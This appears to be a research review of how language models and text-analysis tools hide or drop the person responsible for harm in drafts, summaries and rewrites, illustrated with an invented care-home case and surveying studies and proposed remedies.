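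Poudyal describes these counts as "diagnostic indicators, not perfect annotations", and recommends checking the rules for linking actors to verbs against a parser and a second human coder. The caution is justified, because the agentless share, 97.5 percent, is higher than the nine in ten that Reinhart and colleagues' figures imply for general human writing. Abstracts may have fewer "by" phrases, or the rule may have missed some. The program also linked an actor to any verb that came soon afterwards in the same sentence, and Poudyal acknowledges that this ignores negation and pronouns. It could count "Marsh did not approve the cut" as Marsh approving it, and it would miss "she" in Draft A.

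Poudyal also collected 166 expressions of obligation or responsibility, such as "must" and "accountable for", and coded who had to do what. In 33 of them, about a fifth, the text didn't specify anyone. In another 30, it gave something like a policy or a curriculum instead of the institution or its teachers. These figures are more useful for an audit than the count of 1,152 nominalizations, because each obligation is a case where a reader might want to know who is responsible, while many of the nominalizations may not have hidden anyone.

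### Parsers and lists of names

A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on and labels the relation. In "the night staff was cut", it can identify "staff" as the subject of a passive and check for a "by" phrase. But every verb with a tense in Draft B has a subject, so a program that only checked for subjects would miss the problem. The test must also determine whether the subject is the responsible party.

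Ziems and Yang (2021), in *To Protect and To Serve?*, collected about 82,000 American news articles on police killings and took each victim's name, race and gender from a public database. Their program used these details to find words that referred to the victim, and a second program added later mentions such as "he". A parser could then pick out agentless passives with the victim as subject, such as "He was killed".

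News sources on the right used 2.55 of these passives per thousand words and sources on the left used 1.58, a difference of 61 percent. The gap was partly because the conservative articles mentioned the victim more often. After Ziems and Yang adjusted for this, the difference was 39 percent.

They argue that such a passive completely obscures the actor and effectively removes any blame. That is too strong, because an article can say "He was killed" after a headline that names the police, and readers can then tell who did it. The results show a difference in wording, but they don't measure how many readers couldn't tell who had fired.

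It is also unclear how accurately the program detects passives. One person labelled 50 articles by hand, but the resulting accuracy figures cover only 14 other features, such as whether an article mentioned the victim's age. For some of those features, about a third of what the program found was wrong. Its list of words for police officers includes "twelve", which is slang for the police, so the program would also match the number in "twelve shots".

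The method could still be adapted for an audit by using the brief in place of the database. A program could search for "Marsh" and "the director", work out what "she" refers to, and check whether any of these is the agent of each act on the list. It would handle the last two sentences of Draft A well. The three passives would be harder, because nothing in their grammar refers back to Marsh.

The list of names has to be complete. *Quantifying Media Representation Dynamics Across 25 Years of News Reporting* criticizes Ziems and Yang for counting only police officers as official sources, which classes a police force's press office as unofficial. The paper also notes that articles often introduce a spokesperson with a full title and then use only a surname, so its program reads several paragraphs together. An audit program that read Draft A one sentence at a time would fail to identify Marsh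 after the first sentence.

### Lists of verbs

Some researchers measure agency by the verb. Sap and colleagues (2017) published a lexicon that labels nearly 2,000 verbs by whether their subject seems in control. For example, "searched" gives its subject high agency and "waited" low agency. Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) used the lexicon in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization* to study how *The New York Times* wrote about LGBTQ people. They identified the verbs whose subjects included a word such as "gay" and calculated how many of those verbs carried high agency.

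This works only for people the text names. In Draft B, the lexicon would score Marsh on "waited" but not on the four acts described without mentioning her. It would also give her low agency for waiting, although the delay was her decision and one of the harmful acts in the brief.

A lexicon that scores verbs for agency might still help after an audit has found that a draft names the responsible party. "Marsh cut the night staff" and "Marsh faced a smaller night staff" both name Marsh, but only the first presents her as responsible. A human scorer could use low agency scores to find sentences to reread.

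### Language models as judges

A language model can read the whole draft and answer questions about it, so it could in principle do what taggers and lexicons can't. But it might rely too much on the wording and confuse who acted with who was acted on.

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models (BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon) internally confuse who acted with who was acted on. The study compared each of 94 sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", with a passive that means the same ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and an active sentence that reverses the roles ("the author saved the lawyer"). For each sentence, the researchers recorded the activity of the model's hidden units, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In all four models, the activity for the original sentence was more similar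 to that for the sentence with the roles reversed than to that for the passive. The 117 people who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the sentences with the same meaning to be more similar.

A second experiment used 1,200 sentences with more varied grammar to test whether the models contained information about roles anywhere. A simple classifier using the hidden units was mostly less than 60 percent accurate at telling whether two sentences had the same roles, where guessing gives 50 percent. It did much better with some of BERT's attention heads, which control how much each word draws on the others, and reached 79 percent with the best one. By comparison, about 70 percent of people rated the pairs with matching roles as more similar. So at least one model encoded who did what, though this information had little influence on its overall representation of the sentence.

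The study is only indirect evidence about judges. Denning and colleagues excluded models trained on human feedback, and they didn't ask the models any questions. The newest of the four models dates from 2023, and a current model may have no trouble saying who saved whom. The study's sentences also named everyone involved, while an audit mostly looks for people the draft doesn't name.

The experiment suggests a good way to check a judge before using it. A researcher could give it pairs of drafts that differ only in who did what, such as "Marsh overruled the trustees" and "the trustees overruled Marsh", and see whether its answers change. The test should include drafts like B, where the right answer for most acts is that the reader can't tell from the text who did them.

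Like a human scorer, the judge shouldn't see the brief while it answers, because it may take Marsh's name from the brief instead of the draft. Its answers are easier to check if it has to quote the words that identify her. Invented cases are safer than famous ones because the model's training data may already include who was responsible in a famous case.

The researcher then needs to compare the judge's scores with human scores, separately for each kind of score. If the clause names the agent for 90 percent of the acts in a sample, a judge that always answers "named in the clause" will agree with people 90 percent of the time and miss every omission.

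A small model may work as well as a general-purpose chatbot for this test. In the Canadian study, the researchers trained one on their 100 labelled articles, and it did as well as GPT-4o with a carefully tuned prompt. It can run on an ordinary laptop, which would suit a police force or care home that can't send confidential drafts to an outside company. Such an organization could train a similar model on drafts that people have already scored by hand.

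### Evaluations of model-drafted police documents

Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, has tried out ADA, a tool that drafts witness statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse. An officer checks the draft and agrees on the final version with the witness. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, compared ADA's statements with statements officers had written without it.

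Two cases included statements from both ADA and an officer about the same incident. Microsoft's grammar checker found passives in 14.7 percent of ADA's sentences and 6.2 percent of the officer's in one case, and in 24.5 percent and 3.5 percent in the other. The officers' sentences were longer and so had more room for passives, which means sentence length doesn't explain the difference. Reinhart and colleagues found the reverse for GPT-4o. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that every model avoids passives in every kind of document.

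Walley and Glasspoole-Bird also ran a Biber tagger on 14 statements by ADA and 8 by officers. They found no difference on the dimension that includes passives, though with so few statements they could easily have missed one. ADA's statements were denser with information and less conversational than the officers'. The tagger most often classed them as academic prose, even though a statement is supposed to be in the victim's own words.

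*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), a review of the risks of using language models in police work, says that the Hertfordshire comparison didn't use statements generated from the same data. This is largely true of the 22 statements but not of the two pairs.

None of these measures shows whether a reader can tell who hurt the victim. Even the evaluation's example of an active clause, "someone stole the phone", doesn't identify the thief. An audit of ADA could use the transcript of the call as the brief, list each thing the victim says the offender did, and check whether the statement attributes it to him. It should also look for additions because, as Calder and colleagues point out, they can make a weak case look strong enough to prosecute, or give the defence a reason to doubt a truthful witness.

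American police reports raise another difficulty because the officer who writes one may also be the person who used force. Axon's Draft One tool writes incident reports from body-camera audio. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird describe a randomized trial by Adams and colleagues, which found that the tool didn't save a significant amount of time. They also quote the trial's account of Axon's own study, in which Draft One's reports were about as complete, neutral and objective as others. Neither result shows whether the reports identify the officer who used force.

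An audit could find out whether Draft One removes responsible parties, but it would have to compare each draft with the recording the model worked from. If Draft One writes that "the suspect was taken to the ground" and nobody on the recording says who did it, the model hasn't dropped a name it was given. The officer checking the draft knows who it was, and is responsible for the omission if the final report still doesn't identify that person.

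## What happens to named agents when models summarize or rewrite

When a model summarizes or rewrites a document, a researcher can compare the two texts to see whether the model dropped a named agent. Suppose a care home's file shows that Helen Marsh cut the night staff, and someone asks a model for a shorter or smoother version. The model can leave Marsh out in several ways.

The model may cut the sentence that names the agent. "The night staff was cut from four to two. Helen Marsh made the decision" can become "The night staff was cut from four to two." The model has turned a backgrounded agent into a suppressed one without rewording anything.

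A model may also merge two clauses by turning a verb into a noun. "Marsh cut the night staff, and a resident lay unattended for six hours" can become "Night staffing reductions left a resident unattended for six hours." The new version is three words shorter, but it also makes the reductions the cause of the wait, which the original only suggested.

Sometimes a model keeps an agent's name but obscures what the agent did. If it softens "Marsh cut the night staff" to "Marsh oversaw changes to night staffing", a search for her name won't reveal the problem, but readers no longer learn that she made a cut. Human translators can do something similar. Liu and colleagues cite research on translations of Iranian women's fiction, where softening sexist language can remove a depiction of domestic violence.

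Finally, the user may ask for a different tone. A manager might paste in "Marsh ignored two warnings and cut the night staff to save money", ask for something more professional, and get "Following a review of resources, night staffing levels were adjusted." "Ignored" is a judgment that a neutral report might have to drop. But "Marsh received two warnings and cut the night staff to save money" would be just as neutral and still names Marsh and mentions the cut.

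### What the source had already left out

If a summary doesn't name an agent, the source may not have named one either. American television news, for example, often plays down the officer's part in a police killing, and a faithful summary would do the same.

A researcher who counts missing agents only in the summaries will blame the model for agents that the source articles had already left out. Suppose a set of articles reports 100 harmful acts and names the agent of 70. The summaries keep all 100 acts and name the agent of 63. Of the 37 acts without a named agent in the summaries, 30 had none in the articles either. The model dropped the other 7, which is 10 percent of the 70 agents it was given.

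Researchers also need to compare the final text with the earliest record available. If one model condenses a recorded interview into notes and another turns the notes into a report, comparing the report with the notes would miss whatever the first model lost.

### News articles as summaries and stories

Only one published study seems to have directly measured how often models lose agents named in the source. For *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) collected 2,000 English news articles from seven regions of the world. About a quarter covered neutral subjects such as trade and sport, and the rest covered subjects ranging from fraud and disasters to airstrikes and massacres.

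Three small commercial models (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) shortened each article to about 55 percent of its length. One of the three also retold it as a story of about 200 words, told by an assigned narrator such as a victim, a journalist or the perpetrator. The two models that hadn't written a text then checked it against the article for six kinds of distortion. The examples in the table come from the care home, and the percentages are averages across the judges.

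| Distortion | Example | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing Actor | "Marsh cut the night staff" becomes "night staffing fell" | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Causal Fading | "The cut delayed help" becomes "there was a cut, and help came late" | 2.4% | 16.9% |
| Role Reversal | The resident appears to have harmed Marsh | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claim Laundering | "Marsh said the alarm worked" becomes "the alarm worked" | 44.9% | 34.0% |
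| Selective Omission | The night nurse's warning is missing | 43.7% | 32.9% |
| Invented Addition | Marsh acquires a history of cutting corners | 41.7% | 54.6% |

The judges found that about one summary in 70 and one story in 12 had lost at least one agent. These shares of texts don't give an identification rate, because a text counts once whether it lost one agent or five, and many of the articles about trade or sport may have contained no harmful act.

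The figure for summaries may also miss some lost agents. If a model drops a harmful act along with its agent, the judges should record a Selective Omission, which they found in 44 percent of summaries. Their instructions for that category specifically mention "who-did-what-to-whom", but the published figure doesn't separate lost agents from other lost content. Claim Laundering removes the person who made a claim rather than the one who did the harm, so readers of "the alarm worked" can't tell that the claim comes only from Marsh.

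Park and colleagues think stories lost more agents because the task gave the models more freedom. That is plausible, but the stories were also shorter (194 words on average, against 304 for the summaries), so compression may explain some of the difference.

Agentless passives showed the opposite pattern. A parser found them in 11.6 percent of the predicates in the articles, 9.6 percent in the summaries and 5.9 percent in the stories. By this measure alone, the stories would seem the clearest about who acted.

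One of the articles reported that a man in Cagliari, Italy, had "allegedly raped" his former partner after persuading her to come to his home. In GPT's story, the two of them talk, and the conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". The verb is active, but its subject is the conversation rather than the man.

### Neutral narrators and uncertain judges

That story's narrator was a "neutral observer", and the results for this role are the closest evidence on what a request for neutrality does. When the judges found that a story had changed who did what or why in a way that concerned the perpetrator, they noted whether the change made the perpetrator seem more or less responsible. They recorded 42 such changes in the neutral observer's stories, of which 35 made the perpetrator seem less responsible and 2 more responsible.

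Stories in the perpetrator's voice had far more of these changes (239), but a smaller share were lenient (165). The bereaved relative's stories leaned the other way, with 44 changes that made the perpetrator seem more responsible and 30 that did the opposite, while the investigator's were almost evenly split. So the neutral observer distorted responsibility less often than the perpetrator did, but almost always in the perpetrator's favour. The numbers are small, though, and each article had only one narrator, so the neutral observer's articles may have been easier to soften. Playing a neutral character is also different from following an instruction to sound professional.

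The judges differed widely in strictness. Both judges flagged a missing agent, a less explicit cause or a role reversal in only 0.4 percent of summaries and 6.4 percent of stories. When three of the researchers relabelled 50 disputed cases, they agreed moderately on whether a distortion had occurred (kappa 0.38), but no better than chance on whether the narrator's viewpoint excused it. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but each judge found more of these distortions in stories than in summaries.

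The study included no human summaries, so it can't show whether a journalist would have lost fewer agents. It also didn't test one-line headlines, incident reports or the leading models of 2026.

No one seems to have counted separately how often summaries omit agents named in the source when the source is about police violence or gender-based violence, or is a human rights report. Liu and colleagues analyse a summary of a police shooting, but it is an illustration they adapted from research on the media. Minnema and colleagues had models rewrite Italian sentences about violence against women to change how responsible the perpetrator seemed, not to find out what models leave out by accident.

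### Why a wrong agent is easier to catch

In December 2024, Apple Intelligence, the AI software on Apple's phones, condensed several BBC News notifications into one alert with the false claim that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Prosecutors had charged him with murdering Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The summary kept the suspect and a shooting but changed the victim from Thompson to Mangione. The BBC, which had reported no such thing, complained, and Apple suspended the summaries for news apps the following month.

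If the alert had read "Insurance boss dies in New York shooting", it would have left out the man accused of the killing, but the BBC could not have pointed to a false statement. When a text omits an agent, the people who notice may have no reason to complain. Marsh knows that a report leaves her out, while the resident's family may not know there was anyone to name.

Fact-checking can also miss a deleted agent. "Night staffing fell" doesn't contradict "Marsh cut the night staff", so a check for contradictions will pass it. Park and colleagues had a model check 1,445 stories about harmful events, claim by claim, against the original articles. The model found no contradiction in 562 of them, but at least one of two judges found a missing agent, a weakened cause or reversed roles in 34 percent of those 562. Both judges found such a change in about 5 percent.

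Courts may also find omissions harder to deal with. ScheerPost's *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (2026) reports that the court in the Munich case against Google found that the company's AI summaries contained "independent, new, and substantial statements". A summary that only leaves out Marsh makes no new statement about anyone, so the same reasoning might not apply.

### Softer words and fewer pronouns

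Other researchers have compared sources with models' versions without tracking agents. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) studied morally charged words, the kind that a softer summary would replace. They used 400 news articles in which people had marked about 9,600 such words. Three models summarized 60 of the articles in up to 200 words each.

With an ordinary prompt, the models kept five or six of the marked words per summary. When the researchers supplied the marked words and asked the models to preserve them, the models kept nine or ten within the same length limit, so lack of space doesn't fully explain the softening. A softened summary can still name the agent. In one of the researchers' examples, a neutral summary might read "The NGOs criticized the US plan", which is milder than the article but keeps who criticized whom.

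Rewriting also removes pronouns, and in a first-person account "I" may be the only word that identifies the agent. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that three models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent when they edited human-drafted essays. People who revised essays typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5 percent.

*Voice Under Revision* (2026) also found fewer first-person pronouns after models from three companies rewrote personal narratives. The rewriting changed the style of oral-history transcripts most, followed by Reddit posts and then written recollections that were already fairly formal. This suggests that a carer's spoken account of the night would change more than a manager's memo.

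If a model changes Marsh's "I cut the night staff" to "the night staff was cut", dropping the "I" removes her from the account. But a model can also drop the "I" from "I think" without hiding who acted, so the pronoun counts can't show how many agents disappeared.

### "Framing" in 27 summarization systems

In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) studied many more systems but asked a broader question: whether a summary was "framed", meaning that it made one interpretation of the story more prominent. They compared human-written summaries of BBC articles with 15,499 one-sentence summaries generated by 27 systems, from early models such as BART and GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed.

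An expert in linguistics also labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert on difficult cases. The experts' labels agreed reasonably well with the vote (kappa 0.62). Of the summaries that the models had voted framed, the experts agreed on 77.8 percent. They also considered 16.3 percent of the others framed. The researchers used these two figures to correct each system's score. If p is the share of a system's summaries that the models voted framed, then:

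corrected rate = 0.778p + 0.163(1 − p)

No system can therefore score below about 16 percent or above about 78 percent, whatever its summaries are like.

Several large models scored higher than the human writers. For political news, nearly all the more capable models exceeded the human rate of about 53 percent. Models trained further on the BBC summaries scored lower than their original versions, probably by 8 to 19 percentage points.

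A summary can count as framed because it omits something or because it assigns responsibility, so these rates don't measure how often agents go missing. "A resident lay unattended after night staffing fell" and "Marsh's cut left a resident unattended" could get the same label. A system with a higher framing rate might be dropping more agents or naming more of them.

In an example from Pastorino and Moosavi, a human writer reported that donkey and water buffalo meat "have been sold as burgers and sausages" in South Africa, while a system wrote of a "growing scandal". Only the system's sentence counted as framed, although neither sentence identifies who sold the meat.

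### Claims about Israel, Palestine and Iran

There is very little evidence about whether models drop named agents when they summarize war news, though it is an obvious place to look. A UCLA project aims to measure how model summaries change the political lean, framing and facts of news about Israel and Palestine, and to survey readers about the effects. Its abstract gives no results, and none seem to have been published.

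In *Suffering Without Perpetrators*, Startari (2026) uses the term "humanitarian passive" for AI accounts of conflict that describe civilians' suffering without making clear who caused it. The term also covers active sentences such as "damage to residential areas increased amid tensions".

He proposes a Responsibility Loss Index that compares a new version of a text with its source and scores the loss from 0 to 4. Applied to "Marsh cut the night staff", it would work roughly like this:

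| Score | Criterion | Possible new version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything kept | Marsh cut the night staff. |
| 1 | Agent slightly backgrounded | Marsh's decision cut the night staff. |
| 2 | Agent present but not grammatically active | The night staff was cut by Marsh. |
| 3 | Agent omitted, harm kept | The night staff was cut. |
| 4 | Agent omitted, action turned into a condition | Staffing difficulties grew amid budget pressures. |

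Startari's self-published paper is a proposal and reports no measurements of any model's output, so it isn't evidence that models behave this way. He calls the pattern he expects across different prompts "a hypothesis, not a conclusion". His "low-loss" and "high-loss" summaries appear to be his own illustrations. He plans a collection of 120 to 300 pairs of sources and summaries, and a closing statement says that the article "uses a pilot corpus", but he gives no results from one. The one sample entry doesn't identify a model or a prompt, and its "generated summary" repeats one of his earlier illustrations word for word.

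Startari's other writing is less cautious. His blog post *AI Says Palestinians Are Dying, But Not Who Is Killing Them* presents the pattern to software developers as fact, without data. *The Grammar of Asymmetric Visibility* (Startari, 2026) proposes another index, which would compare how often powerful and subordinate groups keep their role as agents.

The basic idea of comparing a summary with its source is sound. Startari would count it as a loss whether the summary omits a Palestinian armed group or an Israeli army unit, and he wouldn't penalize a model for not naming an agent when the source doesn't support naming one.

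The index needs work. It gives "The night staff was cut by Marsh" half the maximum score for loss, though the sentence omits nothing, and such passives made no significant difference to blame in the police experiment. Startari also wants the index to include the rate of passives. Park and colleagues' stories had about half as many passives as the articles but often lost agents, so they would have scored better than the articles on that part of the index despite the missing agents.

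A single score from 0 to 4 also can't show which of two responsible parties a model left out. In one of his examples about Iran, American sanctions and overcautious banks restrict patients' access to medicines, but the summary mentions only shortages "amid economic pressure and regional tensions". A better summary might keep the sanctions but still omit the banks.

Startari's wider claim about AI-generated language has even less support. In *The Passive Voice in Artificial Intelligence Language*, Startari (2025) writes that passives such as "No exceptions shall be made" appeared "with high frequency" when he gave models policy questions and legal-style instructions. He gives no counts and no human texts for comparison. In the largest comparison with human writing, GPT-4o used agentless passives at about half the human rate, and the tuned Llama models used them about as often as people did.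 Models might still overuse them in official documents, but people use many passives there too, so he would have to count them in both model and human documents.

The pattern he describes does occur. The conversation that "escalated" in Cagliari is a good example, although the crime had nothing to do with war and the sentence wasn't passive. Park and colleagues included 268 articles from the Middle East but don't give a separate rate of vanished agents for those articles.

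## Getting models to keep the responsible party in the text

A user can ask a model to keep Helen Marsh in a report, a developer can train the model to, and a program can check the draft against the notes. Asking takes the least effort, and the usual advice is to ask for the active voice.

### Asking for the active voice

The Stable reports that UN Women and the advertising agency Artplan have launched a campaign in Brazil called Active Voice. They want journalists to stop writing headlines such as "woman is killed", and plan to give newsrooms a guide. They say the active voice makes it explicit that violence against women has a perpetrator. But a headline can be active and still leave out the killer, as in "Jealousy kills woman" and "Woman dies after argument".

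Likewise, if the notes say that Marsh cut the night staff, a model could write "the new rota cut the night staff", which follows the instruction but omits her. This wouldn't be surprising, since Clark and colleagues found that all nine of the larger models they tested already overuse inanimate subjects.

The instruction causes more trouble when the notes don't identify who acted. *CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025* (2025) includes a prompt for simplifying sentences for people with intellectual disabilities, which tells the model to use the active voice and not to add information. If the original is only "The night staff was cut", an active version needs a subject that isn't in the sentence. "Someone cut the night staff" would satisfy both rules, but a model might instead write "night staffing fell", use "budget pressures" from elsewhere in the notes as the subject, or guess that Marsh made the cut.

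Checking that a draft obeys an instruction about voice wouldn't show whether it names the responsible party. *ConInstruct* (2025), a benchmark of how well models detect and resolve conflicts between instructions, includes requests for the active or passive voice, or for a set number of sentences in either. A draft could meet any of these requests without naming anyone.

Some advice for human writers is better. *Notes On Writing Effective Empirical Software Engineering Papers* (2025) recommends the active voice and warns against "zombie nouns" as fake subjects. That warning would rule out "the rota cut the night staff", but it would allow "the rota clerk cut the night staff" even if someone else made the cut, because the subject is a person.

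### Asking who decided

A more direct instruction would be "name who decided each action, or say that the source does not". The table compares the two instructions using invented examples.

| The notes | A draft that only has to be active | A draft that has to name who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh cut the night staff. | The new rota cut the night staff. | Marsh cut the night staff. |
| The night staff was cut. | Budget pressures cut the night staff. | The night staff was cut. The notes don't say who decided this. |
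| On Marsh's orders, the rota clerk took two carers off the night shift. | The rota clerk took two carers off the night shift. | Marsh had the rota clerk take two carers off the night shift. |

This instruction requires the missing information but lets the model choose the grammar, so "the night staff was cut by Marsh" would also be acceptable. It gives the model something true to write when the notes don't identify who was responsible, which should make guessing less likely. It also calls for the person who made the decision, which means naming Marsh rather than the clerk. A user would probably want to limit it to actions that caused harm or made harm more likely, since otherwise the report would fill up with speculation about who did trivial things, such as opening a door.

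*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) uses something similar for another purpose. Its prompt for converting sentences between active and passive includes the rule "If an agent exists, keep it". The model can also mark a sentence as impossible to convert instead of inventing an agent. But the prompt handles one statement at a time, so it wouldn't help if the notes named Marsh two sentences earlier.

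Nobody seems to have tested whether either instruction gets models to name the responsible party more often in a report, so the case for them rests on reasoning alone. Studies of other simple instructions give some reason to doubt that these would work.

The most relevant study is *Voice Under Revision*, in which GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revised 300 personal narratives. When the prompt asked the models only to improve a story and preserve its meaning, the share of clauses with verbs of action or perception fell by 0.31 standard deviations, and abstract nouns such as "situation" became more common. When the prompt also asked them to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone, the share fell by only 0.01 standard deviations, and the increase in abstract nouns was 76 percent smaller.

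However, the models still removed first-person pronouns, and asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced that effect by only about 10 to 15 percent. They also kept removing words such as "because", which a report needs to connect Marsh's decision with the resident's six hours on the floor. The study suggests that such a request may prevent additions better than deletions. If so, a model might follow an instruction not to invent a name more reliably than an instruction not to drop one.

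Asking for light edits doesn't solve the problem either. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, models reduced pronouns by 31 to 56 percent even when making "minimal edits". *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026), which sets out seven style rules for a coding assistant, says that style rules like these make some wordings more likely but "do not guarantee compliance".

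A more specific request may work better. Liscio and colleagues got models to keep nearly twice as many morally charged words by listing the words in the prompt. A user could likewise list each harmful decision with the person who made it, although making that list is much of the work of writing the report.

Researchers could test whether instructions help by giving a model the same briefs with no style instruction, with "use the active voice", and with "name who decided". Some of the briefs should leave out the responsible party. The researchers would then compare how often the model identifies the responsible party, omits an act, or invents a name in each condition.

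### Rewriting news about femicide

In 2023, Minnema and colleagues had models rewrite descriptions of violence against women from Italian news to try to make the perpetrator seem more responsible. For this they assembled a set of roughly matched sentences, some that would make him seem highly responsible and some that wouldn't.

They compared GPT-3 with a model based on mBART, a multilingual model that they trained without exact before-and-after pairs. GPT-3 received either an instruction alone or an instruction with a few examples. They evaluated the rewrites with a questionnaire for human readers and automatic measures.

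A rewrite should show who was responsible without adding facts the source doesn't support, and these goals can conflict. Suppose the original is "Her love for him became fatal." A model could make the man seem far more responsible by writing "He stabbed her to death", but without the rest of the article, it would be inventing the stabbing. If it uses only the original sentence, it can't say much about what he did. It could also write "his brutal love killed her", which sounds harsher but still has an abstract subject. So a higher rating for responsibility doesn't show that a rewrite is accurate or that readers could identify the man.

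mBART and GPT-3 are now several generations old. Current models would surely write smoother Italian, but they would face the same conflict. No later study seems to have repeated the task with them, and later work on such news has gone into assessing articles rather than rewriting them. In the workshops that *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes, participants labelled news about feminicide, and their list of good practices included active wording that emphasizes the perpetrator's responsibility. They noticed that they had few examples of responsible reporting and went looking for more. Anyone who wants to train a model on good examples would have to do the same.

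Other recent projects rewrite news to make it seem less biased, which can conflict with naming agents. *Neutralizing the Narrative* (2025) includes a prompt for removing racial bias from crime reports. The prompt recommends "The individual made inappropriate comments" over a sentence saying that a man used racial slurs toward a particular group. The man is still the subject, but readers don't learn what he said or to whom.

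Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, had a model rewrite headlines from the liberal news channel MSNBC. Replacing emotive words with milder ones made no difference to conservative readers. When the prompt called for a deeper rewrite and allowed passive constructions, conservatives trusted the headlines more and liberals weren't put off. An editor who judged rewrites by trust alone might therefore accept one that leaves out the agent.

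Feroz and Kunst also had models play the part of the readers. In the first experiment, all six models predicted that the milder words would make headlines seem less biased. The model o3-mini predicted a drop of 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 6, but the drop among 176 real conservatives was 0.09, which wasn't statistically significant. Any test of whether these remedies help readers identify Marsh should therefore use human readers.

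### Training models to treat both sides alike

Developers can also change what they reward in training. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 techniques by which a text can covertly favour one political side. Two of them are the agentless passive ("Mistakes were made" instead of "The CEO made mistakes") and nominalization ("The destruction occurred" instead of "The army destroyed it"). According to the paper, both favour whoever the wording hides.

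They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. Half asked it to describe a controversial topic. For each of these topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a right-wing slant. Gemini then judged where each of Qwen's answers fell between the two, using the list of techniques as a guide, and how helpful it was. The reward was:

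reward = balance × helpfulness

An answer scored 4 points for balance if it was at the midpoint, 2 if it leaned slightly and 1 if it leaned strongly. It scored 3 points for helpfulness if it was substantive, 1 if it avoided the question and 0 if it was broken. The total was the product of the two scores, so a balanced answer earned 12 points if it was substantive and 4 if it avoided the question. The other half of the prompts asked how good or bad something was, and answers to those were scored only on helpfulness. This was meant to stop the model from becoming balanced by refusing to say anything.

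To measure the effect, the researchers asked the model for matching answers about 50 pairs of opposed subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. GPT-5.5 scored how evenly each pair of answers treated the two sides. The average evenness score rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, and the helpfulness score rose from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. Both final scores were higher than those of any leading model in the comparison. Three other judges also found large gains in evenness, to between 45 and 60 percent.

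The training clearly changed how the model wrote about politics, but the results don't show whether the model named more agents. The judge gave each pair of answers a single score out of three for all 38 techniques, and Phan and colleagues don't report separate scores for passives, nominalizations or missing agents. The whole gain could have come from other changes, such as fairer adjectives.

A model could get a perfect score without naming who was responsible. If it wrote "mistakes were made" about both Obama and Reagan, it would treat them equally but leave out who made the mistakes. The midpoint between two slanted answers can be just as vague. If one answer is "the police shot a man" and the other is "a man died in an incident", a compromise between them wouldn't be fair.

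The researchers also tested an instruction on its own by giving Claude Opus 4.7 the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its website to encourage even-handedness. The model's evenness score rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent. An instruction to name responsible parties might also reduce helpfulness, for instance if the model left out every decision it was unsure about.

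A developer could adapt the training to reports of harm. The model would write from pairs of briefs that differ only in who made the harmful decision, such as a director in one and a night carer in the other. The developer would reward it for identifying the decision-maker in each brief and penalize it for naming anyone as responsible without support in the brief. Fine-tuning a model on an organization's old reports would be simpler, but it would also teach the model to leave out whatever those reports left out.

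### Linking each name to its source

All these remedies push a model to name people, so they increase the risk that it will name the wrong person. Linking each name to the passage that supports it reduces that risk.

*Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a summarizer that creates such links as it writes. It labels groups of claims from the sources, and the model has to end every sentence with the labels of the claims it used. A program turns these labels into links to the original passages. It then checks whether the passages support both the sentence as a whole and each separate fact in it. If the sentence fails, the program tries to repair it, and deletes it if the repair fails.

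Suppose the notes contain only "The night staff was cut from four to two in March", and the model writes "Marsh cut the night staff from four to two in March". The notes support everything in that sentence except that Marsh made the cut. Checking each fact separately should catch the error, but checking the sentence as a whole might miss it because most of it is right. Deleting the sentence would also remove the supported facts, so it would be better to remove only the name and add that the notes don't identify who decided.

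A link to a staff list wouldn't be enough, because the list shows only that Marsh is the director. Links for whole sentences can also make a reader search through irrelevant material, so *LAQuer* (2025) proposes letting readers select a few words of a summary and see their source. A trustee could select "Marsh cut" and go straight to the relevant line of the minutes.

One of the checking methods in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats any claim without a declared source passage as unsupported. This can make a system look worse than it is, because a true claim fails if the system didn't record its source. The rule is still sensible for accusations, since a model shouldn't name the accused unless it can cite a passage that supports the claim.

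But links don't solve the original problem. "Night staffing fell from four to two" would pass both checks if the source said that Marsh cut the night staff from four to two, because the source supports every fact in it. To catch the omission, a program would also have to check whether the linked passage names a responsible party whom the draft leaves out.

When the system finds the passages also matters. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compares choosing them before writing with searching for support afterwards. Choosing first makes it easier to notice an unsupported addition, but it can lose a qualifier such as "allegedly". Searching afterwards also works on old drafts, but it can replace a sound clause while correcting the one beside it. The paper also points out that a summary can get every name right and still add a plausible cause that nobody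 stated. "Marsh cut the night staff to save money" would be an example if the notes gave no reason.

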